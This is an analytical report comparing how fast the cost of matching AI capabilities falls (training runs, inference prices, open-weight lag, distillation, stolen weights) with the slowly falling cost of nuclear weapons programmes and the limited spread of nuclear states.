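Even when the compute used to train a model is known exactly, the cost can be uncertain by a factor of more than four, because it also depends on the hourly price of the chips and their utilisation. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed, in operations per second, that a training run achieves. For large runs on the H800, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. If DeepSeek had used H800s at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, the run would have cost $22 million. It would have cost $12 million at 35% and $1.50, and $54 million at 15% and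 $3.

### An illustrative calculation

A hypothetical training run costs $100 million today. If methods improve 3× a year and chips 1.3×, matching it costs about $6.6 million after two years and $0.11 million after five. If methods improve 10× a year instead, matching it costs about $0.6 million after two years. Chips matter much less than methods here, since even with no chip improvement, the two-year cost in the first case would rise only from $6.6 million to $11 million.

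GPT-4 offers a crude check on these two rates. Three and a half years after its release, training a model to match it would cost about $0.9 million at the slower rate and about $13,000 at the faster one. The lowest published cost is $0.5 million or less, which is closer to the slower rate. The lowest achievable cost may be lower, because published figures cover only the runs that developers chose to do, and few developers have a reason to find the cheapest way to match an outdated model.

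The calculation also assumes that both rates hold steady for years and that anyone can rent enough chips at the going price. It assumes that the latecomer knows the best methods of the day, although leading companies keep many of theirs secret. It includes only the cost of a single run that works the first time, and leaves out the cost of staff.

### The final run and the whole project

The final training run produces the model a company releases. Before that, the company also pays for smaller-scale experiments, failed runs, synthetic data and models it never releases. Denain and Wu compared the two kinds of spending at three companies. For OpenAI, they used an estimate for 2024 based on press reports. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on computing for research and development (R&D) when they listed their shares in January 2026, so Denain and Wu compared those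 sums with the estimated cost of training the models each had released.

| Company | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

Total R&D computing therefore cost between four and ten times as much as the final runs. The final runs' share of that total is least certain for MiniMax, because about 40% of its training total comes from a guess about one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%. That figure is too low, because Denain and Wu couldn't remove the experiments behind Hailuo from total R&D computing.

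If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, the $5.6 million for V3 would imply $25 million to $58 million of R&D computing. DeepSeek said its figure left out earlier research and experiments, but many people who repeated the number didn't mention this.

Headline figures cover only the final run because its cost is easier to estimate and because a low number is good publicity. Developers often publish a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, which is enough to estimate the training compute. Those details don't show how much compute went into experiments, and companies rarely disclose what they spend on them. One experiment may also serve several later models, so there is no obvious way to divide its cost among them.

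Magic has been unusually open about the difference. Its early attempts to train larger models kept failing in various ways, and it had to build a stable system before it could look for savings. At the prices it gives for its latest runs, the three earlier large runs would have cost $16 million to $21 million, at least 30 times as much as the $0.5 million run. That estimate excludes smaller tests and salaries.

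Staff add a good deal to the cost of a project. In Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on R&D computing in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on R&D computing in six months. If all of those employees were building models, wages would add a third or more to the cost of R&D computing, but some were doing other work. The breakdown doesn't list spending on data separately.

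When a training run is small, labour can cost far more than computing. METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest separate from nanochat in which people try to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, worth very roughly $2,500. At that rate, halving the training time, which is already less than a minute and a half, would cost about $170,000 in labour.

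The main uncertainty about catch-up cost is whether a latecomer has to pay for all this again. A latecomer can read the leaders' papers, copy what seems to work and skip the dead ends, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax's spending fits that prediction but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu don't think three companies are enough to settle the question. Both Chinese companies were also trying to catch up with leading models that kept improving. A developer that only wanted to match a three-year-old model could probably skip more experiments.

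The cost of matching an AI capability depends mostly on whether a working recipe is public. Karpathy published nanochat's code, so anyone can train a GPT-2-level model for less than $100 without repeating the work that made it possible. Magic hasn't published its recipe, so another company that wanted to match DeepSeek V4 Pro Base from scratch would be wise to budget tens of millions of dollars rather than $0.5 million.

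Finally, a developer needs a cluster. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and its $5.6 million figure is a notional rent for the hours it used them. Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $28,000 for an H100 in 2024. At that price, 2,048 H100s would have cost $57 million, not counting servers, networking or buildings.

Renting avoids that outlay only when chips are available. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out. AI laboratories had taken much of the new capacity on contracts of four or five years, some with more than 20% paid up front. 华尔街见闻 reported that by December a buyer could reserve 20,000 GB300s for the following February, so the shortage had eased for customers with enough money.

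## Using or copying a model that someone else trained

Most people who want an AI capability don't need a training cluster, because someone else has already trained the model. They pay only for inference, whether a developer runs the model for them or they run an open-weight model themselves.

### The price of a fixed score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to reach a given score on three tests: GPQA Diamond, a science exam; a set of competition mathematics problems; and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes bugs in real software. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score fell about 5× a year on the science exam and 12× on the mathematics problems, which they summarise as 5× to 10×. The software figure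 was also about 5×, but it is based on only 13 prices and its 90% interval runs from 0.7× to 32×, so the data are consistent with no fall.

To find out how much of this came from better methods, they looked at open-weight models separately. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips. Prices for these models fell 4.6× a year on the science exam. Chips became about 1.4× cheaper a year, which leaves 3.2× for better methods, a broad category that includes better data and distillation. Among all models the fall was a little steeper, probably because sellers of closed models also cut their margins:

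5.3× (total) ≈ 3.2× (methods) × 1.4× (chips) × 1.2× (margins)

On the mathematics problems, methods again account for about 3.3×, but the part left over for margins is 2.5×.

Epoch AI found much steeper falls. On six tests, it tracked the price per token of whichever model was the cheapest to match an earlier model's score at each date. Depending on the test and the score, prices fell between 9× and 900× a year, with a median of 50×. Matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, for example, cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024.

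The range is wide partly because the lines cover different periods. Epoch AI's fastest trends all start after January 2024. When Epoch AI excluded earlier prices, the median rose from 50× to 200× a year, and rates rose even for scores that models had first reached before 2024. Epoch AI infers that prices had recently begun to fall faster at all levels of performance. Its steepest line follows the price of matching GPT-4o's science score through four models in seven months. The price fell 63-fold in that time, and the fitted line extrapolates to 900× over a full year. The slowest lines follow the price of matching the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo over about a year and a half. The level of performance seems to matter too. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of the highest band of science scores fell 31× a year, and that of the lowest only 1.7×. In Roodman and Bye's series, the price also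 falls more slowly as a capability ages.

Gundlach and colleagues offer other reasons why their estimate is lower. The best is probably that they had almost ten times as many models per test, so one unusually cheap model has less effect on the slope. They also count the tokens a model uses, which matters because reasoning models write long answers. But Epoch AI left reasoning models out, and when it checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the test, the largest discrepancy was 200× a year against 400×, so token counts explain a factor of two at most. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that prices fell unusually fast before their data begin, but Epoch AI found slower falls in the earlier period. For anyone planning several years ahead, 5× to 10× a year seems the safer figure.

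Prices fall more slowly for people who buy whatever models are on sale, and they get most of the improvement as better answers rather than lower bills. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that prices halve every 1.1 years among the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years in the middle of the market.

### Why the newest capability still gets more expensive

The cost of running the best available model on the same three tests rose by 3× to 18× a year, even as every older score became cheaper to reach. Gundlach and colleagues explain this with an example. If inference becomes 10 times cheaper but the next small gain in the score takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one did. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

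Some of the apparent progress therefore comes from extra spending. Scores on the science exam rose about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of the test constant. Holding the cost constant made much less difference on the mathematics and software tests.

Waiting a few months can save a lot of money, but the amount varies. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open and closed models on computer-security tasks that both could solve every time. In one pair, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28, a 45-fold saving. In the other, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while GLM-5.2, released four months later by the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12, a 2.5-fold saving. These are list prices, and AISI notes that the actual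 cost of the computing may differ.

### Tens of thousands of chips to train, a few to run

Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The difference comes from the amount of text involved. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token, and generating text takes roughly two, so the compute used to train a model on some amount of text could generate about three times as much.

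DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the compute used for training would be enough to generate about 44 trillion. At a million tokens a day, that would last one user about 120,000 years. Chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training, but this difference is far smaller than the gap between the compute used to train the model and the compute such a user would need.

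In practice, memory determines the minimum number of chips needed to run a model. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte. The largest may now be somewhat bigger, since Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At four bits each, those weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk or in the memory of a single server with eight Nvidia B300 chips.

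Once a developer has released such a file, it cannot recall the copies or, as AISI notes, monitor how people use them. Barnett adds that even if a government had every copy of a model deleted, it might be unable to prove this to other governments.

Running a model for many people takes a lot of compute. If 100 million people each used a million tokens a day, they would use as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's training run in under eleven hours. This is why the big companies keep buying chips after their models are finished. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A small group with a copied model can ask it the same questions as the original developer can, but the group can't run a million copies at once.

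### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models have stayed within a year of the frontier, and several groups measured the gap in 2026. Epoch AI compares the best open-weight model on each day with past leaders on its capability index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses its own combined measure, reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AISI tests computer-security skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also covers these skills, using an index that combines several tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures how long a task models can complete. The most recent measurement, from 3 December, is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

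| Who measured | What they compared | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May | Best at each date | 4 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI | General capability, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| AISI | Computer security, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task, September | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
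| Barry | Computer security, October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Frontier scores, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as catching up. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one unless the closed model is significantly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. If the open model has to score higher, the lag grows from four months to six. The average gap of 8 points on the index implies a similar lag of almost seven months, since Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year.

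It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. In computer security, it has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. In general capability, Epoch AI's estimate of four months is slightly longer than the three-month average it found for 2023 to October 2025. The gap also depends on which model is measured. On the day that Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind.

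Test scores can make an open model look better than it is, as they did with Kimi K3. When Moonshot launched it in July, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison of website coding, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). British and American government testers then found it significantly below the most recent frontier models in computer security (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that it was about six months behind overall, and at least four months. Moonshot had reported all its scores at maximum effort, which typically takes many more tokens than rivals use on similar tests.

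Epoch AI finds more generally that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. The lag in useful ability is therefore probably closer to six or eight months than to three or four.

All these measurements also count from the date a company releases its model. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, and an index can't include a model that outsiders haven't tested. In April 2026, AISI saw unusually large jumps in security skills in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warns against assuming that open models will keep pace.

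### On a single gaming computer

Most households still can't afford a server with eight data-centre chips. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far behind frontier models someone using one gaming GPU would be. It chose Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500 and has about 30 gigabytes of usable memory. A short conversation uses 6.6 gigabytes and other software about 2, which leaves room for a model of around 40 billion weights at four bits each.

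The best models of that size matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was about seven months on GPQA Diamond and a year on LM Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers and choose the better one. EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% the previous December.

The real lag may be longer. Epoch AI acknowledges that small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests. Its estimate also assumes a conversation of 8,000 tokens, while some reasoning models were already averaging 20,000 per answer. At that length, the conversation takes up about 15 gigabytes, and the largest model that fits has about 25 billion weights.

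The estimate is also more than a year old, and the best open models are now too large for such hardware. Kimi K3 has 70 times as many weights as the card can hold. In the talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicted that one RTX 5090 would run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was about level with the closed models of February 2026 on AISI's shorter tasks, so if Osman is right, a gaming computer will be nearly two years behind the frontier by then. This is one practitioner's forecast, while the estimate rests on a measured trend, but it is a reason not to assume that the lag will stay at 6 to 12 months.

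### Learning from a rival's answers

A developer that can't get a rival's weights can still train on the rival's outputs. DeepSeek openly used this method with its own R1 model, training a version of Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5 32B on R1's outputs. In Epoch AI's data on small models, the original Qwen model scored 47% on GPQA Diamond and DeepSeek's version scored 62%.

The US and Chinese governments now disagree about distillation. In September 2026 a US advisory named six Chinese companies over the practice, which Chinese officials have defended.

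How much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up is also in dispute. Kimi K3 provides a little indirect evidence. The blogger thezvi judges it "somewhat distilled" and finds it closer to the frontier in post-training than in pretraining. One would expect this if Moonshot had trained K3 on other models' answers, since answers mostly teach a model how to respond and reason. But it would also fit a company with good engineers and too few chips. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 does so much worse on computer security than on general tests. This is plausible, because developers of closed models block many requests about hacking, which leaves fewer answers on that subject to train on.

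If American companies managed to stop distillation, it would be clearer how much Chinese models depend on it. Distillation would look like a main reason Chinese models had stayed so close if they then fell further behind, but if they kept up, it was probably helpful rather than essential.

However much distillation contributes, it makes catching up cheaper, but the company still has to pay to train its own model and for the answers that model learns from. It can also only imitate a model whose outputs it can get.

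### Stolen weights

Theft is the only way to get a finished model that its developer has neither released nor offered to customers. A thief would avoid the whole cost of development, including experiments.

In the best-known public case, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody leaked them online, where anyone could download them. Meta has since published the weights of several newer models itself, so the leak probably mattered less than it would have for a company that sells access to a model whose weights it keeps secret.

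Stealing a model mostly saves time. If open-weight models reach the same level six or eight months later, stealing a released model saves at most that long. A model that its developer is holding back could be worth more, because the thief also gets a more capable model than anyone else can buy.

Barnett argues that governments that want to restrain dangerous models should stop developers from training them, because afterwards they would have to watch every cluster able to run a copy, including small ones. A developer that plans to build such a model and keep it locked up might, with good security, keep the weights in one place for years. But it would have to prevent every leak, because a single one could not be undone.

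## Nuclear weapons: programme costs and the number of states

A government that steals plans for a nuclear weapon saves only a small part of the programme's cost, because it still has to produce the fissile material, which accounts for most of that cost. Someone who steals an AI model's weights, by contrast, gets a finished product.

*Atomic Audit*, a 1998 study of US nuclear spending edited by Stephen Schwartz, put the Manhattan Project's cost at $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945. Brookings' summary of the study, *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, gives this as $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars.

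The sum in today's money depends on the measure of inflation. By the yearly index in the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index*, $1.89 billion in 1944, when spending peaked, is about $35 billion now. *Atomic Audit* used a measure that shows higher inflation, and its 1996 figure, updated to today's money, is about $45 billion. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) used labour costs to adjust the sum and got $30 billion in 2012 dollars, or about $43 billion now. All figures in 2026 dollars below use consumer prices so that they are comparable.

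### Where the money went

Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which made enriched uranium, accounted for 63% of the Manhattan Project's spending, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, accounted for 21%, according to a brief from the research group NTI. Part of Oak Ridge's share paid for a laboratory, offices and utilities, so the production plants at the two sites made up 74% of the total. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for 4%.

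Wellerstein concludes that the Manhattan Project was more an industrial effort than a scientific one. He argues that German scientists were not too far behind in their understanding, but Germany never came close to building an industry from it. After the war, the US government could publish much of the basic physics because physicists all over the world already knew it. Its official accounts left out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering know-how.

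Some of the cost came from being first. The United States didn't know which method of making fissile material would work, so it paid for several at once. For example, it spent $27 million on plants to make heavy water in case of a problem at Hanford that never arose. A later programme could avoid some of this spending.

Brookings divides the total by the four bombs the project had produced by August 1945 and gets an average of $5 billion each in 1996 dollars. This average is a poor guide to the cost of a fifth bomb, because about 73% of the money was spent on building the plants, which kept working after the war, and only 27% on running them. Wellerstein says nobody at the time really kept track of what one more bomb would cost.

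The total excludes all later spending and the $76 million (in 1996 dollars) that the Army Air Forces spent modifying bombers and training their crews. *Atomic Audit* put the cost of American nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996 at $5.48 trillion in 1996 dollars, including missiles, bombers, defences and waste cleanup, according to *Nuclear Reckoning*, a review of the study in Issues in Science and Technology. The wartime project accounted for 0.4% of that cost.

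### Later programmes and official estimates

In 1967 a group of experts reported to the UN Secretary-General on what nuclear weapons would cost a country that didn't have them. They estimated $104 million for ten warheads over ten years and $188 million for a hundred. Ten times as many warheads would cost less than twice as much because most of the expense is in the production plants. But a modest force with jet bombers, medium-range missiles and a hundred warheads would cost about $1.7 billion over ten years, most of it for the bombers and missiles. A small but more advanced force would cost at least $5.6 billion. These were planning figures, and a country without trained staff or heavy industry would presumably have paid more.

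In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, estimated that the cheapest open programme would cost about $200 million. Such a programme would produce enough material for one bomb a year and face no international controls. A larger secret programme could cost 10 to 50 times as much and might still fail or be discovered. Designing and delivering the weapon would cost extra.

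South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up, so its costs are unusually well known. Officials put the cost of the programme at around 700 to 800 million rand for six completed bombs. At the exchange rate of 1993, when the government disclosed the programme, 800 million rand was about $250 million. At the 1980 rate, before the rand lost about three-quarters of its dollar value, it would be $1 billion. South Africa spent the money over many years, so the dollar cost is somewhere in between. It is also unclear how much the total includes of the country's enrichment research, which served civilian purposes too.

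Pakistan has never published a full account of its spending on nuclear weapons, and the available figures come from officials' boasts and outsiders' guesses. Estimates of Iraq's spending before the 1991 Gulf War run as high as $10 billion, but Iraq never produced a nuclear weapon.

| Programme or estimate | Cost at the time | In 2026 dollars | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, to the end of 1945 | $1.9 billion | $35 billion | Bombers, and all later spending |
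| UN experts, 1967: ten warheads | $104 million | $1.0 billion | Bombers and missiles |
| UN experts, 1967: a hundred warheads | $188 million | $1.9 billion | Bombers and missiles |
| UN experts, 1967: a modest force | $1.7 billion | $17 billion | Later replacement and upgrades |
| UN experts, 1967: a small, advanced force | $5.6 billion | $55 billion | Later replacement and upgrades |
| OTA, 1993: one bomb a year, openly | $200 million | $460 million | The weapon itself, delivery, secrecy |
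| OTA, 1993: larger and secret | $2 billion to $10 billion | $4.6 billion to $23 billion | The weapon itself, delivery |
| South Africa, at the 1993 exchange rate | $250 million | $570 million | Perhaps some enrichment research |

The comparison closest to like-for-like is between the UN experts' estimate for ten warheads over ten years and OTA's for one bomb a year. After inflation, the cost fell from about $1.0 billion to $460 million in 26 years, a factor of 1.03 a year, or a halving about every 22 years. This may overstate the fall, because the UN figure covers finished warheads and OTA's covers only the material.

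### How much cheaper enrichment became

Separative work units (SWU) are the nuclear industry's standard measure of the effort it takes to enrich uranium. Enrichment has a public price because civilian buyers purchase it, mostly to make fuel for power stations.

Gaseous diffusion, the older technology, used about 2,400 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU, while the gas centrifuges that replaced it use about 50. The last large American diffusion plant closed in 2013. Averaged over the 68 years from the end of the Manhattan Project to that closure, the 48-fold saving is a factor of 1.06 a year, which means electricity use per SWU halved about every 12 years. This average is a little misleading, because nearly all of the saving came from a single change of technology.

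The price of enrichment fell much less than its electricity use. In the late 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission charged $26 per separative work unit, or about $250 in 2026 dollars. By 2018, when the world had more enrichment capacity than it needed, the market price had dropped below $40, or about $50 in 2026 dollars, a fivefold fall in 50 years, or a factor of 1.03 a year. After Russia, the largest supplier, invaded Ukraine, Western buyers looked for other suppliers, and by 2025 the price was above $200, almost as high as in the late 1960s after adjusting for inflation.

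Both prices are imperfect measures of cost. The Commission's early price was probably too low, because its plants had been built for weapons and ran on cheap power, and the recent price reflects a shortage. Centrifuges save electricity, but they have to be bought, and commercial plants are expensive.

The steepest decline in cost comes from a much-quoted estimate by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) estimated that a small centrifuge plant, able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, could cost as little as $20 million, or $28 million in 2026 dollars. The Manhattan Project's three enrichment plants cost about $1 billion, or $19 billion in 2026 dollars. The blogger Milan (2025) reproduces Kemp's passage in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*.

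| What fell | Period | Total fall | Yearly fall | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity per SWU | 1945–2013 | 48× | 1.06× | 12 years |
| Price per SWU, to its low point | 1968–2018 | 5× | 1.03× | 22 years |
| Price per SWU, to the recent high | 1968–2025 | 1.1× | about 1.00× | none worth giving |
| Official estimates for one bomb a year | 1967–1993 | 2.3× | 1.03× | 22 years |
| Wartime enrichment plants against Kemp's | 1945–2014 | 680× | 1.10× | 7 years |

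The last row is the least fair comparison. The wartime plants were much larger, engineers built them in a hurry without knowing what would work, and Kemp's "as little as" figure is a lower bound. A fall in cost of 3% to 6% a year seems a reasonable estimate from the other rows, compared with a several-fold yearly fall for AI.

### Nine states instead of twenty-five

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine in January 2026: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. They had an estimated 12,187 warheads between them. These nine and South Africa are the only countries to have built nuclear weapons in eighty years. Five of the ten had done so by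 the end of 1964, and no country has joined them since North Korea's first test in 2006.

Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and warning of what might happen unless such efforts succeeded, so the low count doesn't show that he was wrong. But others also expected many more nuclear states. Although the cost fell slowly, far more than nine governments have long been able to afford a programme. OTA's figure of $460 million is less than Germany or Japan spends on defence in a week.

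### Controls on supply

Governments built most of the present system of controls after 1968. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five countries that had tested before 1967 promise to work towards disarmament. After India's test in 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to restrict what they would sell.

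Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and of those that joined without nuclear weapons, only North Korea has since built them. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes while they were members, and India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. This record can't show how many countries the treaty held back, because countries that don't want nuclear weapons have little reason not to sign.

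Kemp studied the history of centrifuges in twenty countries. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 had acquired them with only minimal technical and human resources, which many of today's developing countries could match. He concluded that access to technology stopped being a real obstacle in the 1970s and 1980s, as the general abilities of states grew while the technology stayed the same, and he argues that restricting it has had little effect since. Kemp also found, MIT News reports, that present nonproliferation policies would not have stopped the historical cases.

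If Kemp is right, any supply-side control will stop working as the rest of the world's industry improves. He wants governments to put more effort into reducing demand, which he thinks requires changing the "cultural, normative, and political organization of the world."

That is hard to do, and his critics have some good replies. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, called the article well researched. But in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, he also pointed out that the American nuclear community had argued over supply and demand since 1945 and that one article was unlikely to settle it.

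Pakistan, Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea, the countries that have most wanted centrifuges for weapons since the 1970s, are a problem for Kemp's view. They all got help or equipment from abroad, and it is odd that they took the trouble and risk of buying if building centrifuges alone was easy. Kemp could answer that buying was quicker and that they would have managed without it. This is plausible for Pakistan and Iran, which have many engineers, but much less so for Libya.

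Controls can also be useful even if some states evade them. They force a buyer into secrecy, which OTA thought could multiply the cost, and they give intelligence agencies something to look for. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya, and two months later Libya announced it would give up its programme. Kemp's evidence shows that a determined state with decent engineers can get past the controls, but not how many less determined states gave up or never began.

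### Guarantees and lack of demand

Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons were allied with a country that already had them. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, which the United States could offer as a reward for not building weapons or threaten to withdraw. American pressure helped end weapons work in South Korea in the 1970s and in Taiwan in the 1980s. The guarantee of protection worked best on countries that depended heavily on the United States.

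Promises to countries outside an alliance have a worse record. Any government now deciding whether to trust one will know that Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet warheads on its soil in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom, and that Russia invaded it twenty years later.

Other countries seem not to have wanted nuclear weapons much, although the forecasters of the 1960s tended to assume that any state able to build a bomb would want one. A bomb can frighten neighbours into building their own, anger allies and take money from ordinary armed forces. Sweden did serious research on nuclear weapons but dropped it in the 1960s. South Africa dismantled its bombs when its regional wars ended and apartheid was nearing its end.

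A rough count suggests that demand matters most. Even lists that include countries which only explored building nuclear weapons name about thirty of the world's more than 190 countries. The other 160 or so never started a programme, so controls on equipment can't have stopped them from finishing one. Many were too poor or had no nuclear industry, and some may have stayed out because the controls made success unlikely, so demand isn't wholly separate from cost. But most of the world's rich countries also stayed out.

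### Why later programmes took longer

Lack of demand can't explain what happened to the countries that did try to build a bomb. The later ones knew that a bomb was possible and could read a good deal about it, which should have made their work easier. But McAllister (2013), introducing a roundtable of reviews, credits the political scientist Jacques Hymans with showing that the common view, that a determined industrial country would need less than three years, is wrong. McAllister quotes that estimate from *The Nuclear Express*, by Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman.

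In *Achieving nuclear ambitions*, Hymans (2012) found that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects launched since 1970 had definitively failed, and that the successful ones usually took far longer than expected. By his count, all seven countries that began a dedicated programme before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded, and they took about 17 years.

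The sample is small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Ten of the seventeen programmes succeeded, including all seven of the early ones. If the ten successes had been distributed at random, that would happen only about once in 160 times.

Hymans explains this by how the programmes were managed. A nuclear programme needs thousands of scientists and engineers to cooperate for years, and it goes best when political leaders leave them to do their jobs. In many of the later programmes, leaders bullied their scientists, set impossible deadlines and promoted people for loyalty. Hymans also criticises what he calls "proliferation determinism", the belief that the bomb is now easy to get and that more nuclear states are inevitable. Hibbs (2013), reviewing the book in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, takes its main lesson to be that management will probably determine whether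 a state gets the bomb or ends up "failing miserably".

War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* reaches a similar conclusion about Iraq and Libya. It describes regimes that looked efficient from outside but were often chaotic inside. Both dictators had weakened state institutions to keep power in their own hands, which left them few ways to run a complicated technical project or check its progress.

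Factors other than management could explain why later programmes did worse. The first countries to try included the richest and most scientifically advanced in the world, so later programmes would have done worse on average even with equally good managers. Later programmes also faced the controls introduced from 1970, the year Hymans uses to separate early programmes from later ones. Some were also attacked, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007.

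The effect of foreign help is some evidence for Hymans. Libya got around the controls and bought a great deal of equipment, but it had little to show for it when it gave up its programme, which suggests that the controls were not the main obstacle. In an interview with The Diplomat (2012), Hymans argued that badly run programmes gain less from outside help and can even be harmed by it. His example was Yugoslavia, whose scientists had made valuable contacts through Western programmes for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. They feared losing those contacts if anyone exposed a weapons project, and their reluctance was a key reason it failed.

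North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, poverty and one of the world's most dictatorial governments. Bad management probably makes a programme slower and more likely to fail, but a government willing to keep paying for decades can still succeed. Much of what a badly managed programme lacks is tacit knowledge, which it can't simply buy.

The explanations are mostly compatible, although their supporters disagree. Most countries never tried to build nuclear weapons, mainly for political reasons. For those that did, controls made the work slower and more expensive, and poor management wasted much of their resources. The falling price of enrichment mattered least, because price has not been the main obstacle for most governments since at least the 1960s.

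### North Korea and Iran in late 2026

North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and has tested six nuclear devices. Nobody outside the country knows how many weapons it has. In August 2026 South Korea's defence minister estimated 80 to 120 warheads, well above the number President Trump had cited, according to i24NEWS's *South Korea estimates North Korea holds up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which publishes Kristensen and Korda's estimates, had put the number at about 50 in January 2025. The difference is probably due more to outsiders' limited information than to growth in the arsenal.

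North Korea began extending its original uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon in mid-September and had finished the exterior by late October (The Straits Times, *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility*, 2026). The IAEA has had no access to the country since 2009, so it can describe the building but can't check what happens inside.

Iran is still a member of the treaty and isn't known to have built a weapon. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites for 12 days in June 2025, and inspectors have not returned to any of them. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the bombing began. The agency can no longer establish the stockpile's size or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

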